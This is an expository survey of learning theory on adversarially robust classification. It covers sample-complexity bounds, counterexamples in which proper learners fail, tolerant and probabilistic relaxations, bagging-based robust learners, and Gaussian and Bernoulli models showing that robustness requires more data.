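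If H limits the Euclidean length of w to W, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√k, and the extra term is rW√k/√n. Yin and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches up to a constant factor, so a tighter proof could not remove the √k. If H instead limits ‖w‖₁ itself to W, the √k disappears. With 784 pixels, √k is 28, and reducing the extra term to a given size takes 784 times as many examples under the first limit as under the second. But the second limit shrinks the class and may exclude the best classifier. In experiments on handwritten digits, a penalty on ‖w‖₁ narrowed the gap between robust training and test error.

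This dependence on k does not contradict the result for halfspaces. The VC dimension of halfspaces is k + 1 even without an adversary, whereas the weight-based bound depends explicitly on k only when there is an adversary. Yin and colleagues therefore argue that the VC result does not explain why adversarial training often generalizes poorly. In one case they cite, a network correctly classified about 96 percent of attacked training images but only 47 percent of attacked test images. However, their own lower bound concerns how well a class can fit noise, and does not show that the best possible learner needs more data.

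### A class with one VC dimension and every error pattern

Montasser and colleagues constructed classes of VC dimension d at most 1 for which d_U is arbitrarily large, so no function of d bounds d_U for all classes. Choose m inputs x₁, …, x_m whose perturbation sets U(xᵢ) do not overlap. For each string b of m bits, let h_b be a classifier that labels one point in U(xᵢ) 0 for each i with bᵢ = 1, and labels every other point 1. Choose the points labeled 0 so that no two classifiers share one and none of them is among x₁, …, x_m.

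For m = 3, let the inputs be 10, 20 and 30, and let the adversary shift an input by at most 1. Read b as a binary number and place the private points of h_b that many tenths above the inputs. The eight classifiers then give label 0 at these points only:

| b | Near 10 | Near 20 | Near 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | – | – | – |
| 001 | – | – | 30.1 |
| 010 | – | 20.2 | – |
| 011 | – | 20.3 | 30.3 |
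| 100 | 10.4 | – | – |
| 101 | 10.5 | – | 30.5 |
| 110 | 10.6 | 20.6 | – |
| 111 | 10.7 | 20.7 | 30.7 |

Every number appears only once, so at most one classifier gives label 0 to any particular point. Shattering two points would require two classifiers that label the first point 0, one for each label of the second. The VC dimension is therefore at most 1.

Now suppose the true label of 10, 20 and 30 is 1. All eight classifiers label these inputs correctly, so without an adversary there is nothing to learn. But an adversary can move 10 to 10.5 and 30 to 30.5, and h_101 mislabels both of those points. h_101 has no private point near 20, so it is robustly correct there. Each classifier's robust errors match its bit string, and the eight strings cover all eight patterns, so the robust loss class shatters the three examples. The same construction works for any m.

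The construction requires each perturbation set to contain 2^(m−1) private points, so with N inputs it works only for m up to about log₂ N. This agrees with the upper bound of order d log N.

### Why no proper learner succeeds

If d_U is large, the standard guarantee for RERM no longer applies, but this does not show that learning fails. To show that, we keep only the classifiers 001, 010 and 100, each of which is wrong near exactly one input. The data consist of two of the three inputs, equally likely and labeled 1. The only perfect classifier is then the one whose private point is near the third input.

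Suppose the learner sees a single example, at 10. It can rule out h_100, but h_010 and h_001 both have zero robust training error. If the other input in the data is 30, h_010 has zero robust error and h_001 has a robust error of 1/2. If it is 20, the reverse is true. The learner can't tell which case it is in, so its expected robust error is 1/4 if both are equally likely.

The general argument uses 3m inputs and the classifiers whose strings contain exactly m ones. The data distribution is uniform over a support of 2m inputs, chosen at random. After m examples, at least 2m inputs remain unseen, and each is in the support with probability at least 1/2. A proper learner must output a classifier that is wrong near m inputs. Even if all m are unseen, on average at least m/2 of them are in the support, so the expected robust error is at least 1/4. Some choice of support must be at least as bad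 as this average, and for that choice the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, by the same step as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

For any fixed m the class is finite, so a larger sample would solve the problem. Montasser and colleagues therefore made one copy of the construction for every m, each on its own inputs, and combined the copies into one class. They also made every classifier label the inputs xᵢ of all other copies as 0, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a classifier from the wrong copy.

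The VC dimension is still at most 1. Each private point gets label 0 from at most one classifier, so no shattered pair can include a private point. Two inputs xᵢ from the same copy always get the same label, and no classifier gives label 1 to two from different copies, so no pair of these inputs can be shattered either. Yet no finite number of examples is enough for a proper learner to reach ε = 1/8 with δ below 1/7, because for every sample size n there is a distribution on the copy with m = n for which n examples are too few.

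A majority vote avoids the problem. Each point is private to at most one classifier, so a vote among any three classifiers from the same copy gives label 1 throughout that copy's perturbation sets. On the distributions in the proof, one example is enough to identify the right copy, and the vote then has zero robust error. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension, and bagging does so with the ordinary sample complexity.

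### What follows for adversarial training

Adversarial training approximates RERM over the networks of one architecture, so it is a proper method. The counterexample means that finite VC dimension and plentiful data cannot by themselves guarantee that a low robust training error carries over to new inputs, even if training finds the worst perturbation every time and minimizes the robust training error exactly. A guarantee has to use another property of the networks, the data or the perturbation sets, as the result for halfspaces does.

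The counterexample does not show that neural networks behave this way. Its classifiers have isolated errors at hand-picked points, and each must be wrong near a fixed number of inputs. The class excludes the constant classifier that would solve the problem, whereas most network architectures can represent a constant. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any neural network class of practical interest has such a gap between proper and improper learning. A large difference between robust training and test accuracy would not prove that one does, since it can also arise in classes where more data would remove it.

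Cullina and colleagues give a less contrived example in which d_U exceeds d. The inputs are the points of a grid with k coordinates, and each classifier labels a single grid point 1 and all others 0. The VC dimension d is 1. If the adversary can change every coordinate by one step, d_U is at least k.

To see this, let the i-th example have −1 in coordinate i and 1 in all the others, with label 0. Consider the 2^k classifiers whose special point has only zeros and ones as coordinates. The adversary can move the i-th example onto the special point exactly when coordinate i of that point is 0, so these classifiers produce every error pattern. The perturbation sets here are of the usual kind, and the classifiers are simple. But if all the labels are 0, a learner can easily do well by placing its special point beyond the largest first coordinate in the training set. A large d_U shows that RERM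 can fail in many ways, but a learner that chooses sensibly among the classifiers minimizing robust training error may not need the extra data.

### Tolerance

The exact size of the perturbations is usually a guess, so a slightly weaker guarantee may be acceptable. In tolerant learning, the learner's robust error at radius r must be within ε of the lowest robust error in H at radius (1 + γ)r. For example, if r = 10 and γ = 0.1, the learner's error under shifts of up to 10 is compared with the lowest error in H under shifts of up to 11.

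This does not make proper learning possible in general. Ashtiani and colleagues modified the counterexample so that the radius does not matter. For each i with bᵢ = 1, the classifier h_b gives label 0 at the points xᵢ + r/p, xᵢ + r/p², xᵢ + r/p³ and so on, where p is a prime reserved for b. These sequences never share a point, so the VC dimension is still 1. Because h_b errs arbitrarily close to xᵢ, it makes the same robust errors at every radius, so tolerance gives the learner no advantage.

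A small departure from proper learning is enough, however. Ashtiani and colleagues run RERM at the larger radius, then smooth the result by giving each input z the majority label that the RERM classifier assigns within distance γr of z. Isolated errors like those in the counterexample take up no volume, so the majority vote removes them.

The proof reduces the problem to finite perturbation sets. Suppose the smoothed classifier errs at some z within distance r of x. The RERM classifier must then be wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. That ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x and fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^k of its volume. By VC theory, a finite set of points in the larger ball, of size about d(1 + 1/γ)^k, includes a point from every error region this large, for all classifiers in H at once. An adversary restricted to this finite set would therefore also have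 found an error. With N equal to the size of the set, the d log N bound gives a sample size, up to further logarithmic factors, of

(d(k log(1 + 1/γ) + log d) + log(1/δ))/ε.

The learner does not need to construct the finite set. A variant that assigns each input the label of the nearest point on a fine grid also works in the agnostic setting, with ε² in place of ε.

The bound is linear in d, a large improvement in early 2025, when the best general bounds without tolerance were exponential in d. But it also includes the factor k log₂(1 + 1/γ), where k is the input dimension. For 784 pixels and γ = 0.1, this factor is about 2,700. The 2026 proofs by Montasser and by Hanneke and Shaeiri need neither tolerance nor this factor, so the method's main remaining advantage is its simplicity, since it takes one run of RERM and a local vote.

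Raman, Subedi and Tewari proved in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that RERM is a tolerant learner even without the vote if errors are never isolated. This means that whenever a classifier in H errs at a perturbation in the smaller set, it also errs throughout some small ball of perturbations containing that perturbation. Halfspaces with norm-bounded perturbations meet this condition.

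### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

In 2022, Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed another relaxation, probabilistic robustness. An input counts as an error only if the classifier mislabels a random perturbation of it with probability greater than ρ. The perturbation is drawn from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a ball. The isolated errors in the original counterexample have probability zero, so they no longer count. *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) reports that Robey and colleagues showed this makes proper learning possible for certain classes, sometimes with exponentially fewer examples than worst-case robustness requires.

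This definition gives weaker protection, since an attacker can search for the rare perturbations it ignores. Robustness to random changes may give little protection against such a search. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, training on random noise hardly helped.

For every ρ below 1, Raman and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn, even under the relaxation. They replaced the private points with regions. In each ball, every classifier mislabels a shared region of probability exactly ρ, the most the definition allows. If bᵢ = 1, h_b also mislabels a small private region in ball i, which puts the total mislabeled probability over the limit. With ρ = 0.1 and m = 3, each ball has to hold four private regions, which fit if each has a probability below 22.5 percent. The rest of the proof is unchanged, including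 the values 1/8 and 1/7.

The difficulty arises because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 when the share of mislabeled perturbations passes ρ. If the loss instead grows gradually with that share, minimizing it on the training set works for every class of finite VC dimension. One such loss is the share divided by ρ, capped at 1. Raman and colleagues proved that about dL²/ε² examples are enough, ignoring logarithms, where L is the maximum slope of the loss.

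The learner can also keep the abrupt cut-off if it is compared only with classifiers that meet a stricter limit ρ* < ρ. A proper learner then needs about d/((ρ − ρ*)²ε²) examples. The proof uses a loss that rises steadily from 0 at ρ* to 1 at ρ. This loss lies between the abrupt losses with cut-offs at ρ* and ρ, and its training value is close enough to its expected value to relate the two.

Ordinary RERM, which trains against the worst perturbation, has a similar guarantee if an input counts as an error only when the classifier mislabels more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations. With about d/(ρ²ε²) examples, this error rate is at most ε above the lowest worst-case robust error in H. The guarantee holds for any fixed distribution over the perturbations, and the learner does not need to know the distribution. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is 10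 million examples at ρ = 0.1 and a billion at ρ = 0.01. It grows without limit as ρ approaches zero.

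## Bagging: robust learning at the ordinary data cost

Tolerance and probabilistic robustness weaken the guarantee enough that RERM, or a learner close to it, can meet it. The alternative is to keep the worst-case guarantee and let the learner output a predictor outside H. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues proved that this works for every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets. However, their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in d, and no one reduced it to the ordinary rate until 2026.

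### The boosting learner of 2019

The 2019 learner runs RERM on every batch of a fixed size, proportional to d, that it can form from the training set. It then searches for a majority vote among the resulting classifiers that is correct at every perturbation of every training example. The perturbation sets may be infinite, but two perturbations are interchangeable if they have the same correct label and each classifier gives both the same prediction. The learner keeps one perturbation of each kind, which leaves a finite list.

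The vote comes from boosting, a technique that combines many mediocre classifiers into an accurate one. In each round, the learner gives more weight to the perturbations that earlier voters got wrong and adds a classifier whose weighted error is below 1/3. Such a classifier always exists because, by ordinary PAC theory, the list contains a small set of perturbations for which any member of H that labels them all correctly has a weighted error below 1/3. The classifier that RERM returns labels them correctly if its batch contains the training examples they come from. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the voters are right at every perturbation on the list.

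Zero robust training error proves nothing by itself, since RERM achieves that too. The vote generalizes because a small part of the training set determines it. Suppose the batches behind the vote contain k examples in total. For any particular choice of k examples, the other n − k had no influence on the vote, so they serve as a test set. A vote with robust error above ε passes that test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−k). There are at most n^k choices, so by the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

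robust error ≤ (k ln n + ln(1/δ))/(n − k).

This argument never counts the patterns of robust errors that H can make, so it doesn't matter if d_U is infinite.

The size of k depends on how many voters the learner needs. That number is about d*, the dual VC dimension, which is the largest number of classifiers in H for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. A random selection of about d* voters reproduces the proportions of the full vote at all inputs at once, by the uniform convergence argument with classifiers and inputs in swapped roles. With about d examples per voter, k is of order d·d*, and the learner needs on the order of

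(d·d* log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε

examples in the robustly realizable setting.

For halfspaces d* equals d, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, but no larger. Suppose H contained 2^(d+1) classifiers that produced every possible pattern of labels, each on some input, and number them with strings of d + 1 bits. For each position in the string, there would be an input that every classifier labels with its own bit at that position. H would then shatter those d + 1 inputs, which contradicts the definition of d.

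For d = 10, d* can reach 2,047, so d·d* can reach 20,470, compared with 10 in the ordinary bound. At ε = δ = 0.01 and ignoring constants, this means about 30 million examples instead of 1,460. The computation is even worse, because it requires on the order of n^d runs of RERM, or 10³⁰ for a thousand examples. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a linear dependence on d was possible and suggested bagging as one of the improper methods worth considering.

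### A graph of datasets

In *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro looked for the best possible learner for a given class H and a given U. They started from the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which has an average error of at most d/(n + 1) in ordinary learning. When two labelings differ at only one input, the algorithm decides in advance which to favor. It fails against an adversary because the learner sees only a perturbation z of the test input, and two perturbations of the same input can lead to different graphs and contradictory predictions.

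Their graph covers all cases at once. Its vertices are all the datasets of n labeled examples on which some classifier in H makes no robust errors. An edge connects two datasets that share n − 1 examples if their remaining examples have opposite labels and the adversary can change both into the same input z. In the blood test, suppose the adversary can shift readings by up to 10, and the training set consists of a healthy reading of 20 and a sick reading of 80. The learner must classify a reading of 45. The original reading could be 36 from a healthy patient or 54 from a sick one, and in either case some cut-off makes no robust errors on all three examples. An edge therefore connects the two possible three-example datasets, and its direction determines the prediction at 45.

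Every way of directing the edges gives a learner. Its expected robust error is at most 1/n times the largest number of examples in any one dataset that have an edge pointing away from that dataset. Directing the edges to minimize this number gives a learner that is close to optimal. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust error over robustly realizable distributions is at most four times that of the best learner with n examples.

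The graph also yields a dimension D for each pair of H and U. D is the largest n for which the graph has a finite subgraph where, however the edges are directed, some dataset has outgoing edges for at least a third of its examples. H is robustly learnable under U exactly when D is finite, and learning it in the realizable setting takes on the order of D/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors.

This dimension covers cases where the VC dimension greatly overestimates the number of examples needed. One example is the class of halfspaces through the origin in a space with infinitely many coordinates, where the adversary can change all but k coordinates arbitrarily. The VC dimension is infinite, but on the order of k examples are enough, because the learner can discard the corruptible coordinates and learn a halfspace on the remaining k.

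However, D is hard to calculate, and the 2019 learner gave only an upper bound of about d·d* for a general class. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that D is at most a constant times d, for every U. Robust learning would then have the same worst-case sample complexity as ordinary learning, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Two proofs by bagging

Montasser proved the conjecture in August 2026, with a learner far simpler than the one from 2019. For each voter, the learner picks a random length t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them. It outputs the majority vote of about d* + log(1/δ) such classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error of the vote is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, so the learner needs on the order of

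(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. The dual VC dimension now affects only the number of RERM runs, and Montasser proved that for some classes no method can do with fewer than d* of them.

Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same rate independently and published in September. Their variant, binomial bagging, keeps or drops each training example by the toss of a fair coin. They also proved the agnostic rate of order

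(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

without extra logarithms. Both papers disclose help from AI models, with Hanneke and Shaeiri writing that their main ideas emerged from a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

These are the rates of ordinary learning, and no learner can improve on them for all perturbation sets. When U(x) = {x}, the adversary cannot change the input, so the lower bounds for ordinary learning apply to robust learning too. The upper bounds hold for every U, including those that allow infinitely many perturbations.

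For perturbation sets of N inputs, the vote also removes the factor of log N from the earlier bound. According to Montasser and colleagues' 2019 paper, proper learners cannot always avoid that factor.

### Why a vote succeeds where one run fails

If we fix a single perturbation φ(x) for each input x before seeing any data, bounding an RERM classifier's error rate at φ(x) is an ordinary learning problem. Composing the classifiers in H with φ does not raise the VC dimension above d, and in the robustly realizable setting RERM makes no error at any perturbation of a training example x, including φ(x). The classical bound therefore limits the probability of an error at φ(x) to the order of (d/n) log(n/d), however many perturbations U(x) contains.

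This bound does not guarantee that a single RERM classifier is robust, because it holds only for a perturbation φ chosen independently of the training set. The adversary sees the classifier before choosing φ, so the most damaging φ depends on the training set. In the class with private points, every classifier errs somewhere near many inputs, although very few classifiers err at any given point.

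If RERM classifiers from a huge number of independent training sets vote on an input x, the adversary's best choice is the perturbation of x at which the largest share of voters is wrong. That share depends on the data distribution and the RERM rule, but not on any one training set, so the worst perturbation is a valid φ. The share of wrong voters at the worst perturbation, averaged over inputs, is therefore at most of order (d/n) log(n/d). The vote fails on x only if this share reaches one half, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most twice its average.

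Montasser's proof follows this route. It removes the logarithm by bounding the average of the squared share, using Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's result for votes among three classifiers.

To compute the robust error of one run, we take the worst perturbation for each training set and then average over training sets. For the vote, we reverse the order. If different runs err at different perturbations of x, the result is close to 1 in the first order and close to 0 in the second.

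A real learner has only one training set, so it must use resampled versions of it. These overlap heavily, so the proof must show that the errors of the predictors trained on them are still spread out enough.

### Counting the mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove this by counting. They take n examples on which some classifier in H makes no robust errors, run RERM on each of the 2ⁿ subsets, and let the resulting classifiers vote. To test the method, they remove each example in turn, form the vote from the remaining n − 1, and check whether it is correct at every perturbation of the removed example. They claim that q, the number of examples on which the vote fails, is at most 60d, however large n is.

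Each of the q failures has a witness, a perturbation zᵢ of the removed example xᵢ at which the vote without example i is wrong. At least half of the subsets that omit i therefore produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. Half of all 2ⁿ subsets omit i, so at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ classifiers are wrong at zᵢ.

This holds for every witness, so the classifiers are wrong on average at q/4 or more of the q witnesses. Let g be the fraction of classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more of them. Each of these is wrong at no more than q witnesses, and each of the others at fewer than q/5, so the average is at most gq + (1 − g)q/5. Since the average is at least q/4, g must be at least 1/16.

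The proof now counts the same classifiers from the other side. Each classifier produces a pattern of errors on the q witnesses. The witnesses are q fixed points with fixed correct labels, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma H can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns if q ≥ d. At least 2ⁿ/16 subsets lead to a pattern with q/5 or more errors, so some single pattern of this kind must come from at least

2ⁿ / (16 (eq/d)^d)

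different subsets.

But a subset that contains example i cannot produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ, because RERM is correct at every perturbation of the examples it trains on. All the subsets behind this one pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples. Only 2^(n−q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d, which is larger than the right side, about 16 · 163^d, for every d ≥ 1, so q is less than 60d.

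The perturbation sets have dropped out. The proof needs only one witness per failure, so their size and shape never enter the calculation.

This count gives a bound on the robust error because examples drawn independently from the same distribution are interchangeable. Training on n examples and testing on a new one is therefore the same as drawing n + 1 examples and holding one out at random for testing. The expected robust error is at most 60d/(n + 1), which is just under 1 percent for d = 10 and 60,000 training examples.

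The constant 60 is chosen to work for every d. For d = 10, the last inequality fails at q = 349, so about 35,000 examples are enough for the same guarantee. In ordinary learning, the one-inclusion graph algorithm guarantees an expected error of 1 percent with 999 examples. Equality up to a constant factor therefore allows a factor of about 35 here, although nothing suggests that the real factor is that large.

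To turn this average into a guarantee that holds with high probability, the learner forms a separate vote from the first t examples, for each t from about n/4 to n − 1, and takes a majority over these votes. Each vote is tested on the next example, which was not used to form it. By the leave-one-out bound, these tests produce at most 60d ln 4 (about 83d) failures in total on average, and a concentration argument shows that the total is unlikely to be much larger. If the final majority is wrong at some perturbation, at least half of the separate votes are wrong there too, so its robust error is at most twice their average robust error.

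Running RERM on all 2ⁿ subsets is infeasible, but a random selection of them is enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri's method needs about d* + log(n/δ) subsets for each t. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, whereas boosting rounds must run one after another.

### When no classifier is robustly perfect

In the agnostic setting, RERM makes robust errors on its own training examples. For a simple majority vote, the argument above would then bound the robust error only by roughly twice the lowest in H, or about 40 percent if the lowest is 20 percent. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore score each input by the share of voters that give it label 1, and learn the cut-off from data. They average the scores over a range of votes trained on between one third and two thirds of the examples, and choose the cut-off that makes the fewest robust errors on the last third.

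Choosing the cut-off is a one-dimensional problem like the blood test. The classifier is robustly correct on an example with label 0 exactly when the highest score in U(x) is below the cut-off, and on an example with label 1 exactly when the lowest score in U(x) is at or above it. Each example therefore reduces to a single number, and thresholds on such numbers have VC dimension 1.

The scores themselves are accurate because each subset is a random half of the data. On the half it trains on, an RERM classifier makes no more robust errors than the best classifier for the whole sample. At fixed witnesses, its errors on the two halves differ on average by at most the order of √(dn), as in ordinary learning. Let R* be the lowest robust error in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error of the learner is at most

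R* + C · ( √(R*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n ).

This bound has the same form as the optimal bound of Mathiasen and colleagues for ordinary learning, with R* in place of L*. Montasser also gives an agnostic learner. It uses RERM to find the largest subset of the training set that some classifier in H labels robustly, then boosts the bagging learner on that subset. Its bound multiplies d by log² n, which is about 130 for 100,000 examples.

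An adversary can still increase the number of examples needed by raising the lowest achievable error, as in the blood test without an empty margin, where that error rose from zero to 20 percent. For a class with d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, moving from L* = 0 to R* = 0.2 raises the order of the bound from 1,460 to about 31,000 examples. This does not contradict the theorem, because an ordinary problem whose best classifier errs 20 percent of the time has the same bound.

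### Conditions and open questions

The theorem compares worst cases, so it limits the gap between robust and ordinary learning on any particular distribution but does not rule one out. For example, there is a gap for two Gaussian clusters.

The learner must also know U(x) for every training example and be able to run RERM exactly. The counting proof relies on these conditions to guarantee that no voter errs on any perturbation of an example it trained on. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this for a network, because it may have missed a damaging perturbation. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether bagging adversarially trained networks would still improve their robustness on new inputs. The proof doesn't cover such networks, and training hundreds of large ones would be expensive.

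Bagging outputs a majority vote, which is unavoidable for some classes but not for all. A majority vote among thresholds, for example, is itself a threshold, with the median cut-off. More generally, Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number p of a class H, the smallest integer p ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers in H, some member of H agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/p of the collection disagree with it. For thresholds, p is 2. If p is finite, a proper robust learner needs on the order of (p·d log p + log(1/δ))/ε examples, so p must be infinite for the class that no proper learner can robustly learn.

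The main open theoretical question is how many examples a particular pair of H and U requires. The VC dimension gives the right answer only for the worst U. Bagging cannot be the best method for every U, because it uses only the perturbation sets of the training examples, and Montasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that any learner with this limitation sometimes fails completely.

Their example consists of triples of points, each with a positive point, a negative point and one in the middle. Every classifier in H labels the end points correctly, and H includes every possible labeling of the middle points. In each triple, the adversary can move only one of the end points to the middle, and a coin toss decides in advance which one. A learner given U everywhere needs no training data, because it can give each middle point the label of the end point that can reach it. A learner given U only at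 the training examples has to guess in every triple it has not seen. For any sample size, some distribution over enough triples keeps this learner's expected robust error at 1/6 or more. H has infinite VC dimension, so the 2026 bounds do not apply to it.

The dimension D gives the number of examples needed for each pair up to logarithmic factors, but its definition involves every way of directing the edges of a graph. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that a simpler quantity works as well. It is the largest n for which there is a finite collection of datasets of size n where, for every example in every dataset, the collection also contains a dataset that replaces only that example, with one of the opposite label that shares a perturbation with it. If U(x) contains only x, this quantity is the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri list the conjecture first among the problems their theorem leaves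 open.

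## Two Gaussian clusters: one example against the square root of the dimension

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known distribution on which robust learning takes more examples than ordinary learning. One example is enough for ordinary learning on this distribution, while robust learning takes a number that grows roughly with the square root of the input dimension.

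The data form two round clusters, one for each label y, which is +1 or −1. The positive cluster is centered at an unknown vector θ and the negative one at −θ. Here d is the number of input coordinates, not the VC dimension, and θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. Each example gets its label y from a fair coin toss, and its input is yθ plus Gaussian noise in every coordinate, with standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). The adversary can change every coordinate by up to r.

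Take d = 100 million, σ = 65 and r = 0.5. A guess based on one coordinate is right only about 50.6 percent of the time. But a learner that knew θ could compute the score θ·x, the sum of all the coordinates weighted by θ. For positive inputs the score averages 100 million, with a standard deviation of 650,000, so its sign is practically never wrong. For a typical θ, the adversary can lower the score by about 40 million, which still leaves it 92 standard deviations above zero. A nearly perfect robust classifier therefore exists, and the only difficulty is finding it.

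### Learning from one example

Given a single example (x, y), the learner sets w = yx and labels new inputs by the sign of w·x. This w is θ plus noise 65 times as long as θ, so w is almost perpendicular to the ideal direction. The cosine of the angle between them is about 1/65.

The classifier is still good enough, because the noise in w is unrelated to θ and nearly cancels out of the product w·θ, which stays within about 1 percent of 100 million. For a new positive input, w·x averages about 100 million, with a standard deviation of σ times the length of w, or 42 million. The average is 2.37 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier errs on 0.9 percent of inputs. In general, the ratio of the average to the standard deviation is about √d/σ². Schmidt and colleagues therefore let σ grow with d^(1/4), so that one example remains just enough in any dimension.

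An adversary can make this classifier mislabel nearly every input. As with any linear classifier, the worst attack lowers the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of those weights are noise, and the reduction comes to 2.6 billion, 26 times the average score.

With n examples, the learner can average the vectors yᵢxᵢ, which divides the noise in w by √n. The cosine between w and θ rises to √(n/(σ² + n)). For a typical θ, the score withstands the attack once this cosine exceeds about 0.8r, or 0.4 in the example. When n is much smaller than σ², the cosine is roughly √n/σ, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to r²σ², and therefore to r²√d.

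The adversary's success rate falls abruptly, from more than 99 percent of inputs with 700 examples to about 1 percent with 875. Schmidt and colleagues proved that 64r²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1 percent when σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and r is at most 1/4. When r is at most d^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough even against the adversary.

### Why no learner escapes the cost

The lower bound covers every learner, including nonlinear ones and those with unlimited computing power. Suppose that nature draws each coordinate of θ from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, what the learner can know about θ is summed up in its posterior distribution, the distribution of θ given the data. This is a Gaussian centered at

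m = n/(σ² + n) · (the average of the yᵢxᵢ).

Given the data, a new positive input is distributed as m plus Gaussian noise, and a new negative input as −m plus the same kind of noise. If no coordinate of m is larger than r in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from every positive input and add m to every negative one. Both clusters then have the same distribution, centered at zero. The altered input carries no information about the label, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average.

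It remains to find how often m is this small. Before the data arrive, each coordinate of m is normal with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)). The expected robust error is therefore at least

½ · P( √(n/(σ² + n)) · max |vⱼ| ≤ r ),

where v₁, …, v_d are independent standard normal variables. With 28 examples in dimension 100 million, the standard deviation is 0.081. The largest of the 100 million coordinates stays below 0.5 with probability 93 percent, so the expected robust error is at least 46.5 percent. A constant classifier, which needs no data, has 50 percent.

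Schmidt and colleagues simplify the bound to a robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 whenever n ≤ r²σ²/(8 ln d). This limit on n is of order r²√d/log d, and in the example the bound applies only up to n = 7. The bound is on the error averaged over θ, so for at least one θ the error is at least that large.

The shift by m depends on the training data and not on the classifier, so the same shift works against every learner that uses those data. This is a simple version of what happens with neural networks, where images altered to fool one network often fool another. The attacker also does not need to adapt to the classifier. The bound still holds if the cluster centers move by up to r per coordinate between training and testing.

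The number of examples needed for robustness depends on how much the learner knows about θ in advance. If it knew that θ was one of a million vectors drawn at random beforehand, a single example would be enough to identify the right one, because any two such vectors are more than 200 standard deviations of noise apart. Schmidt and colleagues similarly note that an algorithm for images could avoid the lower bound by building in prior knowledge that fits real images, even if it would fail for most other θ.

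### The best possible learner

In the example, the lower bound becomes useless at about 35 examples, while averaging needs 875. A 2019 result by Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues settles what happens in between. They used optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to find the best robust classifier for two Gaussian clusters with known centers. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar restate the result more simply in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020).

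Let the centers be μ and −μ, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise. Let z be the permitted shift that makes μ − z shortest, measuring length in standard deviations of the noise. An optimal attack moves every input by the same z toward the opposite cluster, even when this is not enough to make the clusters coincide. The best robust classifier is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z), and its error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the length of μ − z.

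Given the training data, the learner in the lower-bound proof faces exactly such a problem, with centers m and −m. The best shift cancels every coordinate of m that is smaller than r and reduces the others by r. The best learner therefore drops the small coordinates, which the adversary could erase anyway, and shrinks the rest. Its error follows from the formula:

| Examples | Ordinary error of averaging | Robust error of averaging | Lowest possible robust error |
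|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 100% | 50% |
| 28 | under 0.01% | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 100% | 39% |
| 150 | under 0.01% | 100% | 16% |
| 212 | under 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 875 | under 0.01% | 1% | under 0.01% |

Robust learning in this example thus takes about 200 examples, a quarter of the estimate based on averaging. In high dimensions the best learner needs on the order of r²√d/log d examples, so the logarithm in the lower bound cannot be removed, at least when θ has normally distributed coordinates. At that sample size only a small fraction of the coordinates of m exceed r, but d is large enough that they suffice for classification.

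### Coordinates that are only black or white

Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, has nearly the same ordinary sample complexity as the Gaussian model but a very different robust one. Each coordinate of an input is +1 or −1, as in an image with only black and white pixels. The unknown θ is a vector of signs, and each input coordinate equals the corresponding coordinate of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ and is flipped otherwise.

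With d = 100 million and τ = 0.0077, one coordinate matches its class 50.77 percent of the time, which makes it about as informative as in the Gaussian example. Learning from one example again gives an ordinary error of 0.9 percent. Linear classifiers also need the same increase in data to be robust. Averaging needs about 880 examples to withstand changes of 0.0077 per coordinate with an error of 1 percent. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learner restricted to linear classifiers needs on the order of r²d/log d examples, which is √d/log d at the relevant scale here, r of order d^(−1/4). Against changes larger than 3τ, or 0.023, a linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6 however much data it learns from.

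A learner that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 avoids this problem. A coordinate that moves by less than 1 keeps its sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly. One example then gives a robust error of 0.9 percent for every r below 1, so this learner tolerates changes more than 100 times larger than averaging did.

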